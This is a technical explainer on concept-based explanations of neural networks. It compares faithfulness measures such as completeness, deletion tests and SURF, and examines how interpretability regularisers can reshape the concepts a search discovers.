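# Faithfulness and human interpretability in concept discovery: what interpretability regularisers add and what they hide

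## What concept discovery is, and the choice it has to make

Concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a class name, through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Concept discovery methods search these lists for patterns that recur across many inputs and help explain the outputs. In a network that recognises zebras, for example, one pattern might correspond to stripes. Researchers first developed these methods mainly for image classifiers and now also apply them to language models.

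Older explanation methods score the individual pixels of one image and show the scores as a heatmap. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in their review of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that a heatmap may show where the evidence is without showing what it is. A bright patch on the side of a police van could mean the lettering, the paint or the row of windows, and readers tend to decide for themselves which it is. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cite an experiment in which people shown identical explanations of this kind confidently found support for contradictory conclusions.

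Researchers turned to concepts to close that gap, but a pattern that plays a large part in a network's computation may not be one that any person would recognise. Designers of discovery methods therefore have to decide whether to push the search towards recognisable patterns or accept whatever patterns it finds.

### From a photograph to a score

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can be split in two at one of its internal layers. The first part, *h*, turns a photograph *x*, such as one of a police van, into the numbers at that layer, called activations. The second part, *g*, turns the activations *h*(*x*) into a raw score, or logit, for each class, including "police van". The whole model is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)), and a fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

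Nothing in the network indicates which layer is the right one to split it at. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the layer closest to the output and work backwards until the user is satisfied. Later layers draw on larger regions of the image and hold more abstract patterns than earlier layers do.

The arithmetic is simplest at the last layer before the output. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, made their cut there in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. This layer lays a grid over the photograph and computes 2,048 numbers for each location, so that the location over a wheel carries numbers that depend largely on the wheel and its surroundings. The network then averages over the grid, which leaves one list φ of 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph.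 Each class has its own list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and its logit is

logit = *w* · φ + *b*,

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose there were three numbers instead of 2,048. If the van's activations are (2, 1, 0), the weights for "police van" are (1.5, −0.5, 1) and the constant is 0.2, the logit is 3 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.7.

### Neurons, directions and subspaces

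A concept here is a recurring pattern in the activations, whether or not anyone has a word for it. The literature uses the term more loosely. Poeta and colleagues count four uses, ranging from attributes that people define in advance to snippets of text. The closest to the sense used here is what they call an unsupervised concept basis, a cluster of similar samples that the network has learned. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). They distinguish this number from the pattern behind it, because the pattern can hold more information than a single number.

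The simplest candidate for such a pattern is a single neuron, which is one entry in the list. In the three-number example, the first entry might be high whenever a photograph contains blue lights. But a pattern often spreads over several entries, and then a direction describes it better. A direction is a fixed mixture of entries, such as equal parts of the first and second. Projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the pattern is present. A concept can also take up several directions. These span a concept subspace, which is a plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin, and any mixture of them counts as an instance of the same concept.

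A concept that spans a plane can keep information that a single direction loses. Suppose a second photograph has the activations (1, 2, 0). On the "equal parts" direction it gets the same score as the first photograph, (2, 1, 0), since 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, but its logit is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, against 2.7 for the first. A concept made of that one direction therefore loses a difference that affects the model's output, while a concept made of the whole plane of the first two entries keeps it. Two separate single-direction concepts would keep the same information, but the reader would have to name two things where there may be only one.

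Vielhaben and colleagues rank the options from most to least restrictive: single neurons, directions at right angles to one another, directions at any angle, and subspaces of any orientation and number of dimensions. They argue against requiring right angles because nothing in training would produce them, and two parts of one animal may well correspond to directions less than 90 degrees apart. Even the least restrictive option assumes flat structure. That is reasonable at the last layer, because only a weighted sum follows, but they grant that curved structures might matter at earlier layers, where the remaining steps of the network are not linear.

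### Concepts that people supply and concepts that a method finds

Someone who already suspects that stripes matter to a zebra classifier can test this directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known tool for doing so, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects photographs that show the concept (30 from an image search were enough in some of the paper's experiments) and random photographs, runs both sets through *h*, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the side with the stripes.

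The second half of the procedure tests whether the class depends on that direction. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes the directional derivative ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*, where *g* here is the zebra logit alone. This is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Even two random sets of photographs will yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from one half.

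The same test could be used for lettering on police vans. At ResNet50's last layer, the score could only be 0 or 1, because the derivative there depends only on *w* and *v* and so has the same sign for every photograph. In earlier layers, the derivative varies from image to image, so the score can take values in between.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and supplied examples for. Ghorbani and colleagues criticise this limit, and their own method, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), needs no supplied examples. ACE cuts the photographs of one class into segments at three levels of detail, runs each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. In the Inception-V3 classifier, the important groups for "police van" included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van did not matter.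 For "basketball" the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. An analyst choosing concepts to test might never have thought of jerseys, but the researchers found one in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

Concept discovery usually learns patterns first and only then attaches labels that mean something to people, according to *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models. These labels can be tentative. Vielhaben and colleagues explained one photograph of a police van with five discovered concepts and a remainder. After looking at the images that activated each concept most, they suggested that the five could be windows or livery, livery again, blue lights, a building, and tyres. Two of the five share a label, and one seems to lie outside the van. The list also differs from the one ACE gave, but the comparison is loose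 because the classifiers differed as well as the methods. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) says that searches without labels find concepts that are important to the model but not necessarily interpretable to humans.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked that the examples of a concept be meaningful on their own, that they resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts, and that the concept be important for the network's prediction. A pattern can meet the third condition without meeting the first two, which concern the people who look at the examples rather than the network.

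### Explaining a finished model, or building one around concepts

TCAV and ACE give post-hoc explanations, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model (Koh et al., 2020), the network first predicts a list of named attributes and then computes the class from those predictions. A police-van classifier of this type might have one unit for blue lights and another for lettering, and its builders would need training photographs labelled for both.

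Building concepts into a model does not by itself make them readable. Some designs use no labelled attributes and let concepts form while the network learns the classes, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) observes that users of such a model have to work out what the concepts mean. Whether people specify the concepts is therefore a separate question from whether the concepts enter before or after training, and *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) sorts the image literature by both. What follows mostly concerns one combination, the discovery of unlabelled concepts in a finished model.

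Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two approaches. A model that explains itself is simpler to interpret, but it can be costly for someone who already has a working model. Adding an explanation afterwards avoids that cost, but the explanation may not correctly reflect what happens inside the model. This concern grows when a designer requires readable concepts. In a bottleneck model, training for readable concepts changes both the computation and the explanation, because the model computes its output from those concepts. A post-hoc method leaves the computation fixed, so optimising for readability changes only the explanation and may make it less faithful to the model.

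### What a regulariser does

The usual way to apply such a push is a regulariser. Most methods that learn from data look for the answer that minimises some measure of error. A regulariser is a second term in that search, which rewards a property the designer wants for other reasons:

total = error + λ × penalty.

The penalty is small when the answer has the desired property. The number λ sets how much that property counts, and at λ = 0 only the error matters.

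Fitting a line *y* = *ax* to the two points (1, 2) and (2, 4) shows the trade-off. The line with slope *a* = 2 passes through both. If we add a penalty of λ*a*², which favours shallow lines, the best slope becomes 10 / (5 + λ). At λ = 5 the slope is 1, and the line misses the points by 1 and 2. Regularisers can never improve the fit to the data being fitted. Statisticians use them anyway because real data contain noise, and the shallower line may do better on new points.

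In a second case, the regulariser barely worsens the fit. Suppose the data require only that two numbers *a* and *b* add up to 2. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly, such as 1 and 1 or 5 and −3. A tiny penalty on *a*² + *b*² picks out a pair very close to 1 and 1 and leaves the fit almost intact. Here the regulariser determines what the data leave open. It matters a good deal which of the two cases concept discovery resembles, and the answer may vary from one method or network to another.

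In concept discovery, the error term usually measures how badly the concepts reproduce the activations or the model's output. An interpretability regulariser adds a reward for properties that designers expect to make concepts readable, typically that a concept's examples look alike, that concepts differ from one another, or that only a few are active at a time. A designer can also build such a preference into the method as a constraint, such as right angles between directions, which leaves no λ to reduce. Kůr and colleagues note that many discovery methods minimise reconstruction error together with regularisation or constraints. They cite the 2023 method of Vielhaben and colleagues as one that instead uses algebra to reconstruct the activations exactly.

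### The claim

Yeh and colleagues wanted a set of concepts complete enough to recover the model's predictions, but they judged that completeness alone would not make the concepts coherent or meaningful to people. They therefore chose to add an "interpretability regularizer" to the completeness objective. It draws each concept closer to the image patches most like it and pushes different concepts apart. They also write that if a set of concepts scores high on completeness and still makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on concepts that are hard to explain.

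Four years later Vielhaben and colleagues made the opposite choice. In their paper's closing discussion, they explain that their method, which groups activations into subspaces, leaves out any "interpretability-enforcing regularizers that could obfuscate the original structures learned by the model". They put faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation reflects what the model computes, ahead of what they call identifiability with known human concepts. (In statistics, "identifiability" instead means whether the data single out one answer, as they failed to do for *a* and *b* above.) Earlier in the paper, they warn that regularising a post-hoc explanation for interpretability might make the model appear more interpretable than it is.

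They say this matters most for auditing and scientific discovery. A person who checks the police-van classifier before deployment needs to know if the logit depends on the building in the background, but a search that favours tidy, van-like concepts might miss it. In scientific discovery, researchers train a model on data they do not yet understand and study the model as a stand-in for the unknown relationships. Vielhaben and colleagues give the example of finding sub-classes of cancerous cells in tissue images, where a sub-class that no pathologist has described cannot resemble a concept that pathologists already use.

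They acknowledge that leaving out the regularisers may make the explanation harder to understand. Deep networks will most likely not rely entirely on human-like features, so the unregularised result "might obfuscate non-expert human users at first sight". They use the same verb for the harm regularisers may do, which is to obscure the model. They are firmer about the benefit, and write that leaving the regularisers out lets them guarantee that the concepts cover the model's original reasoning structure. The value of that guarantee depends on what it means for a set of concepts to cover a computation.

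## Faithfulness and completeness: what it means to cover a model's computation

Researchers test whether a set of concepts covers a model's computation by trying to reconstruct the model's output from the concepts alone. If the amounts of lettering, blue lights and tyres in a photograph are enough to work out the logit for "police van", those concepts have captured whatever mattered for that logit. Other tests measure how far the output falls when concepts are removed, and the same concepts can do well on one test and badly on another.

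### Faithfulness as a distance between two outputs

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, define faithfulness by comparing the model's output with a prediction made from the explanation:

error = average over inputs *x* of *d*( *f*(*x*), *s*(*E*(*x*)) ).

*f*(*x*) is the model's output, such as its list of logits. The explanation *E*(*x*) consists of the amount of each concept in the input and a weight for each concept's importance. The surrogate *s* turns the explanation into a predicted output, and *d* is a distance between the real and predicted outputs, such as their absolute difference. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every input, which makes the error zero. Kumar and Ahuja write the average error as an integral over all possible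 inputs, but most possible images are noise, and in their experiments they average over a test set.

In the three-number network from earlier, the "equal parts" direction gave the same score to two photographs with logits of 2.7 and 0.7. Any surrogate that uses only this score must predict the same logit for both, so its absolute errors add up to at least 2, an average of at least 1 per photograph.

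A low error can also be misleading. Suppose every police van in the test set has both blue lights and lettering, and the network relies only on the lettering. An explanation based only on the lights would still reproduce the outputs very well. An analyst would need photographs that show one feature without the other, or an experiment that removes one of them, to expose the mistake.

### Why the surrogate has to be simple

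The information that the concepts lose sets a minimum error, but a powerful surrogate can reach that minimum with concepts that explain very little. For example, a method could cut the network at an early layer, call every number there a "concept", and use the rest of the network as its surrogate. This method would have exactly zero error, but the reader would learn nothing from it.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate represents the mental arithmetic a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A reader can weigh five concepts and add them up but can't run a second neural network in their head, so an explanation that needs one only moves the difficulty from the original model to the second network.

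They also want the surrogate to use everything the explanation shows. If an explanation gives blue lights twice the importance of tyres, the measure should get worse when that ratio is wrong, which it cannot do if the surrogate ignores the importance weights. The distance should also cover every class, because a surrogate that always matches the model's top class can still be badly wrong about the others.

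They judge that both earlier surrogate-based measures fail all of these requirements. One comes from ICE (invertible concept-based explanations), a discovery method whose surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the rest of the model. The other is the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues.

### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh and colleagues start from concept scores. For each patch of an image they take the dot product of the patch's activations with each concept direction. Values below a threshold become zero, since a low value only means that the patch is not close to the concept. Let *v*(*x*) be the resulting list of scores. The completeness of a set of concepts is then

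η = ( sup*_q* P[ *y* = argmax *g*(*q*(*v*(*x*))) ] − *a* ) / ( P[ *y* = argmax *f*(*x*) ] − *a* ).

In the numerator, *q* maps concept scores back to activations, *g* is the rest of the model as before, and argmax picks the class with the highest output. P is the share of validation inputs for which that class is the true label *y*, and "sup" takes the highest such share over all possible *q*. The denominator contains the full model's accuracy. Both subtract *a*, the accuracy of random guessing, so a score of 0 means the accuracy is no better than chance and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's.

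Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. If guessing is right half the time, the best map from those four concepts alone would classify about 89% of the reviews correctly (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4).

The score depends on true labels, which is odd for a measure of how well concepts explain a model. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) point out that whether a loan applicant later repaid the loan has no bearing on how the applicant's profession influenced the model's decision. They therefore replace *y* with the model's own prediction. The change matters wherever the model makes mistakes, because under the original formula reproducing a mistake does not raise the score, and a map *q* that corrects some mistakes could even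 push the score above 1.

Feng and colleagues also prove that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, completeness depends only on how often one can correctly guess the prediction from the concept. Suppose half of all photographs show blue lights, and the model answers "police van" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Guessing "police van" exactly when there are lights will match the model's answer 85% of the time. Completeness therefore measures sufficiency, or whether the concept is enough to determine the answer. They argue that TCAV is closer to a measure of necessity.

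(Vielhaben and colleagues use "completeness" for another quantity, which they compute from the class weights. In this section the word always has the accuracy-based meaning.)

### When all but one of the concepts are worth nothing

Yeh and colleagues use an artificial example to show why a set of concepts needs a score as a whole. Each of *m* concepts is independently present with probability one half. The model computes their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise.

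Someone who knows every concept except the last knows whether the count so far is odd or even, but the last concept is equally likely to flip that or leave it unchanged. Their best guess is right half the time, the same as chance, so *m* − 1 of the *m* concepts together have a completeness of 0. Adding the last one raises the score to 1.

A designer who drops one concept from such a set because nobody can name it therefore loses the entire explanation. Ranking the concepts one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each is worthless alone. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss these concepts too, because its derivatives assume a roughly linear relationship between concept and output. Their own importance score, ConceptSHAP, handles this case better. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which define a concept's importance as the average amount it adds to completeness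 across all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the XOR example, only the last concept added raises the score, and each concept comes last equally often, so each gets 1/*m*.

Real networks are rarely as extreme as the XOR example. At the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum, so leaving out one concept changes the logit only by that concept's contribution. The problem XOR illustrates can arise at earlier layers, where concepts can still interact.

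### What a high score with unreadable concepts means

The completeness score does not depend on human judgement. If the score is high but people cannot make sense of the concepts, the concepts still contain the information needed to recover the answers. Yeh and colleagues therefore suspect that such a network relies on concepts that are hard to explain.

The suspicion may be wrong, because the method may have described readable patterns in an awkward way. Suppose the first activation in the three-number network tracks blue lights and the second tracks lettering. The directions "equal parts of both" and "first minus second" span the same plane as those two activations. Apart from the effect of the threshold, a suitable *q* can convert one pair of scores into the other, so both pairs are about equally complete, but people might recognise only blue lights and lettering. Alternatively, the high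 score may come mostly from *q*. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for it, far more than a reader could follow. A high score is therefore evidence about the network only once somebody has looked for a more readable set that scores as well and has checked that a simple surrogate would do.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests came to concept discovery from work on heatmaps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes the original procedure, pixel-flipping, which removes pixels from the most to the least relevant and monitors the network's output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, adapted it to concepts:

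1. Write the activations as an approximate mixture of concept directions, *u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u_k**v_k*, where *u_i* is the amount of concept *i*.
2. Rank the concepts by their importance for the class.
3. Set the amount of the top concept to 0, pass the altered mixture through the rest of the model, and record the output.
4. Remove the next concept in the ranking, and continue until none remain.
5. Plot the output against the number of concepts removed and take the area under the curve.

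A small area under the deletion curve means the output dropped sharply early on, so the top-ranked concepts mattered. Insertion instead starts from a mixture of zeros and adds concepts. *FACE* (2025), which proposes a newer discovery method, still uses deletion and insertion as its two measures of faithfulness.

Some methods delete a concept from the input, and others from the activations or the weights. ACE paints grey over the concept's pixels, while Vielhaben and colleagues inpaint the region, filling it with plausible surroundings. CRAFT, which splits activations into non-negative parts, sets the concept's coefficient to zero. CDISCO, which finds concept directions by singular value decomposition, can set the associated model weights to zero.

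Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these tests for two reasons. The first is that it is unclear how to delete a concept. Covering the tyres in an image with a grey patch adds the patch to the image and keeps the tyres' outline. Setting a concept to zero inside the network is no more neutral. In the three-number example, removing the "equal parts" direction from (2, 1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). The logit falls from 2.7 to 1.2, but the first activation also falls from 2 to 0.5. If that activation tracks blue lights, the deletion has removed most of the blue-light signal too.

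Their other objection is that deletion produces inputs unlike any real one. The −0.5 above is an example, because the activations at ResNet50's last layer are never negative. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, imagine a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". A test that blacks out pixels would therefore misrepresent why the classifier recognises dogs. They also describe an attack by Slack and others that changes the model only on unrealistic inputs, so that explanations no longer reveal a bias the model still has on real ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) supports the milder concern, that unnatural inputs distort the test. It compared pixel-flipping with random masking on ImageNet photographs and found that both the missing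 information and the unnatural scatter of isolated pixels lowered the network's output.

### What defenders of deletion can answer

One answer is to remove random concepts as a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that removing the three concepts with the largest contributions cut a model's accuracy to 12.87%, while removing three random concepts that also counted in favour of the prediction cut it to 47.80%. Deleting three concepts cannot by itself explain the gap, but the size of the disturbance might explain part of it, because removing the largest contributions moves the representation further from normal.

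Another remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images so that they are no longer out of distribution. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that this tests a different model from the one in use.

Deciding what it should mean to remove a feature is harder, and researchers have debated this for Shapley values of ordinary input features. "Off-manifold" methods replace the removed feature with a fixed or randomly drawn value regardless of the other features, which can make the input unrealistic. "On-manifold" methods use only values that are plausible given the remaining features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for the on-manifold approach and offers two ways to learn it from data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued on causal grounds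 that one should instead draw the replacement independently of the other features.

If the police van's lights and lettering always occur together, a realistic replacement puts the lights back wherever there is lettering, and the test can never separate the two. On-manifold methods can therefore credit a feature that the model ignores, as Yeh, Lee and colleagues note, and they need a lot of computation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the data. On that view, faithfulness favours the plain kind of deletion because it concerns the model. However, a model's behaviour on inputs it will never meet is a poor guide to what it does in practice. Minorics and Blöbaum themselves later helped to propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics,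 2023), which keeps the independent replacement but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

Deletion tests are easiest to defend at the last layer, where each logit is a sum of contributions. Fel and colleagues prove that deleting concepts in order of contribution gives the best possible deletion curve there. A weighted sum also behaves the same way on unrealistic inputs as on realistic ones. Given (0.5, −0.5, 0), it returns 1.2, which is lower than before by exactly the 1.5 that the "equal parts" direction contributed. The objection about unrealistic inputs therefore hardly applies to concepts deleted just before the output, though it applies fully to deleted pixels and to earlier layers. The uncertainty about what counts as zero remains.

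Even a flawless deletion test does not show that an explanation covers the whole computation. A steep curve shows that the listed concepts influence the output, but not that they are the only ones that do. If an explanation lists the lettering and the tyres but omits a background building that the model also uses, deleting the lettering will still cause a sharp drop in the output.

### SURF, a surrogate that only adds

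Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, copies the form of the last layer, where the logit of class *i* is *w_i* · φ + *b_i*. The weights *w_i* can be written as α*_i* *v_i*, where α*_i* is their length and *v_i* is a direction of length 1. The last layer therefore measures how much of a direction is present and multiplies it by an importance, which is what a concept explanation is meant to do. In the three-number example, the weights (1.5, −0.5, 1) have length 1.87 and the activations (2, 1, 0) score 1.34 on the corresponding direction, so 1.87 × 1.34 + 0.2 gives back the logit of 2.7.

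SURF's surrogate applies the same recipe to the discovered concepts:

predicted logit of class *i* = α*_i*₁*u_i*₁ + … + α*_iK**u_iK* + *b_i*,

where *u_ik* is the amount of the class's concept *k* in the input and α*_ik* is the importance that the discovery method assigned to it. There is nothing to train. The surrogate also has no need to rebuild the activations, so it can do without concepts that describe the image but do not affect the class.

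Two metrics measure the distance. With *N* test images, *C* classes, real logits *y_i* and predicted logits *ŷ_i*, the first is the mean absolute error

SURF_MAE = (1/*NC*) Σ*ₓ* Σ*ᵢ* | *y_i* − *ŷ_i* |.

The second compares the probabilities *p_i* and *p̂_i* that the model's formula derives from those logits:

SURF_EMD = (1/2*N*) Σ*ₓ* Σ*ᵢ* | *p_i* − *p̂_i* |.

This is a form of earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that must move between classes to make the two lists equal. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. It always lies between 0 and 1. Logits have no fixed scale, and averaging over many classes can obscure an error in the top class. But probabilities don't capture every difference in the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja therefore report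 both measures.

### The sanity check

There is no existing set of explanations with known degrees of faithfulness for testing a measure, so Kumar and Ahuja made three whose order is clear in advance. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a smaller set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, where it reached about 95.6% accuracy. The first explanation is perfect because it copies the last layer. Each class has one concept, which is the direction of its weight vector, and the concept's importance is the length of that vector. The second explanation has the same concepts but random importances between 0 and 1. In the third, the concept directions are random as well. With a sound measure, the error should be zero for the first explanation, higher for the second and highest for the third.

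The table gives averages over ten random seeds. Each cell lists top-1 agreement, the share of test images for which the surrogate and the model pick the same class, followed by the probability error SURF_EMD.

| Explanation | Completeness surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%; 0.865 | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0%; 0.865 | 100%; 0 | 97.5%; 0.862 |
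| Random importances and concepts | 97.6%; 0.125 | 3.3%; 0.882 | 1.3%; 0.883 |

The completeness surrogate gave 97.6% agreement for concepts that were pure noise and 9% for the explanation copied from the model. With the random concepts, it usually predicted the model's top class even though its logits were off by 168 on average. The ICE surrogate handled random concepts but gave random importances a perfect score because it never uses importances. Only SURF ranked all three explanations correctly.

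The 97.6% is strong evidence against trained surrogates, though some details weaken it slightly. In the perfect setting, multiplying each concept score by a constant gives the logit, so the scores contained all the information needed, and the 9% must result from how the surrogate was set up or trained. Kumar and Ahuja rebuilt the measure with one concept per class, whereas Yeh and colleagues had used dozens of concepts shared among classes. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same surrogate to match logits instead of class probabilities, top-1 agreement stayed near 6% throughout, but the average logit error rose from 0.54 for the perfect explanation to 1.72 for the fully random one, which is the correct order. An unreliable surrogate is still a serious fault in a measure, because a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether it came from the concepts or from the surrogate's training.

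SURF's success is partly built in, because a surrogate with the form of the last layer was bound to return zero error for an explanation copied from that layer. The middle row is more instructive. There, SURF picks the same class as the model 97.5% of the time but misplaces almost all of the probability. Someone who checked only the winning class would have called those random importances faithful. The row also shows how heavily SURF depends on the scale of the importances. ICE takes its importances from TCAV scores, which are shares between 0 and 1 and were never meant as multipliers, so a poor SURF score can reflect unsuitable weights as well as poor concepts. This matters for Kumar and Ahuja's later ranking of seven discovery methods, which uses SURF.

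They left deletion tests out of the sanity check because they had already judged such tests unreliable. Their case against deletion is therefore based on argument and on results from feature attribution, without a direct comparison like the one that revealed problems with the completeness surrogate.

SURF works only at the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave its extension to earlier layers for future work. It is limited to that layer because its surrogate is linear, which also makes it easy to read. In the XOR example, the best weighted sum of the concepts predicts one half for every input, so a linear surrogate would give a poor score to a set of concepts that completely determines the output. For earlier layers, an analyst still has to use a trained surrogate or deletion.

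## What interpretability regularisers do to the concepts found

A regulariser changes which concepts a search finds, and a faithfulness measure can only score the concepts that were found. Yeh and colleagues make this change easy to study because they add their preference for readable concepts to the completeness objective as a separate term.

### One term for coherence, one for distinctness

Each of the *m* concepts is a direction *c_k* of length 1, and Yeh and colleagues rescale the activations of every image patch to length 1 too. The dot product of two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The search maximises

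log P(true label, given the concept scores) + *R*,

where the first part stands in for completeness and *R* is the regulariser:

*R* = (λ₁ / *mn*) Σ*ₖ* Σ*ₚ* *a_p* · *c_k* − (λ₂ / *m*(*m* − 1)) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *c_j* · *c_k*.

In the first double sum, *p* runs over the *n* training patches whose activations *a_p* lie closest to concept *k*. In the second, *j* and *k* run over all pairs of different concepts. The divisors turn both sums into averages.

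The first term pulls each concept towards the average of its nearest patches, much as a clustering method would. This helps readers, who will see those patches as examples, because patches close to one direction tend to look alike. However, directions that no patch lies near get little reward, even if the network uses them. Suppose patches of bodywork come in two types, with activations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the network tells them apart by subtracting the second number from the first. The direction it uses is (0.71, −0.71), which has a cosine of only 0.14 with the nearer type. The average direction (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of 0.99 with both types and gets a far larger reward, although it cannot distinguish them.

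An invented example shows the effect of the second term, which penalises similar concepts. A network uses two directions 60 degrees apart, one for a van's windows and one for its livery, and the method looks for two concepts. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the true pair has a penalty of 0.5 × λ₂, while a pair at right angles has none. The search will therefore turn the directions to right angles whenever this worsens the rest of the objective by less than 0.5 × λ₂.

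The coherence term does little to prevent the turn. If each direction started exactly on its patches and turned outwards by 15 degrees, its cosine with them would fall from 1 to 0.97, which would lower the coherence term by about 0.03 × λ₁. Yeh and colleagues give the two weights equal values in all their experiments, so the gain from turning is about fifteen times this decrease.

Completeness may not prevent it either, because both pairs span the same plane and so are about equally complete, like the two descriptions of blue lights and lettering earlier. A patch that shows only windows scores 1 on the original windows direction and 0.5 on the livery direction, but 0.97 and 0.26 on the new pair. The explanation therefore makes windows and livery look nearly separate, although the network represents them as related. As with the two numbers that had to add up to 2, the regulariser settles what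 the fit leaves open, but here the network already has its own angle between the two directions, and the regulariser replaces it.

The penalty is also linear in the dot product, so it keeps falling as two directions move more than 90 degrees apart. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 × λ₂ lower than at 90 degrees. A penalty on the squared cosine would be lowest at 90 degrees. If completeness did not depend on the directions, the two terms with equal weights would balance only when the directions were about 158 degrees apart.

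With more than two concepts, the penalty does little to prevent duplicates. The sum over pairs equals the squared length of *c*₁ + … + *c_m*, minus *m*, so it depends only on how far the directions cancel out. Two copies of one direction and two copies of its opposite therefore reach the lowest possible penalty. Averaging over pairs weakens the penalty further. Yeh and colleagues looked for 70 concepts in a classifier of 50 animal species, with both weights set to 10. With that many concepts, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 adds only about 0.004 to the penalty. They deleted one concept from every pair with a cosine above 0.95, which left 53.

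### What the experiments tested

To check whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues made artificial images for which they knew the correct concepts. Each image contained up to 15 shapes in random colours, and its labels depended only on the first five shapes, through rules such as "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present". For each discovered concept, graduate students looked at the ten nearest patches and picked the shape the patches shared. Each of the 20 students judged two methods, so every method had eight judges.

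The comparison methods were k-means, which groups activations around central points; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most; and ACE, in two versions, one using square patches and the other image segments.

| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Answers matching the majority, out of 5 | Automatic alignment with the true shapes |
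|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

The full method clearly performed best, but the table provides little evidence about the regulariser's effect. A reward for readability should mainly affect the third column, where the gap is small because people usually agreed about what the other methods' concepts showed. The methods differed more in whether their concepts showed the right shapes. Yeh and colleagues attribute repeated and irrelevant concepts to a lack of completeness. They attribute only mixtures to a lack of coherence, such as a PCA concept whose ten patches all contained two shapes.

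They also report no ablation that removes the regulariser. Their only ablation removes the completeness term and keeps the regulariser, and the completeness score drops sharply. The closest evidence is a sensitivity test on the artificial images, in which completeness and alignment both stayed above 0.93 while each weight varied between 0.05 and 0.3. This shows that the method tolerates a range of weights, but it doesn't show what the method would find without the regulariser.

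The artificial images also suited the regulariser, because the five shapes looked different, appeared independently of one another and never overlapped. A preference for coherent, distinct concepts therefore favoured the correct concepts. A harder test would have included a model whose concepts were related, like the windows and livery above.

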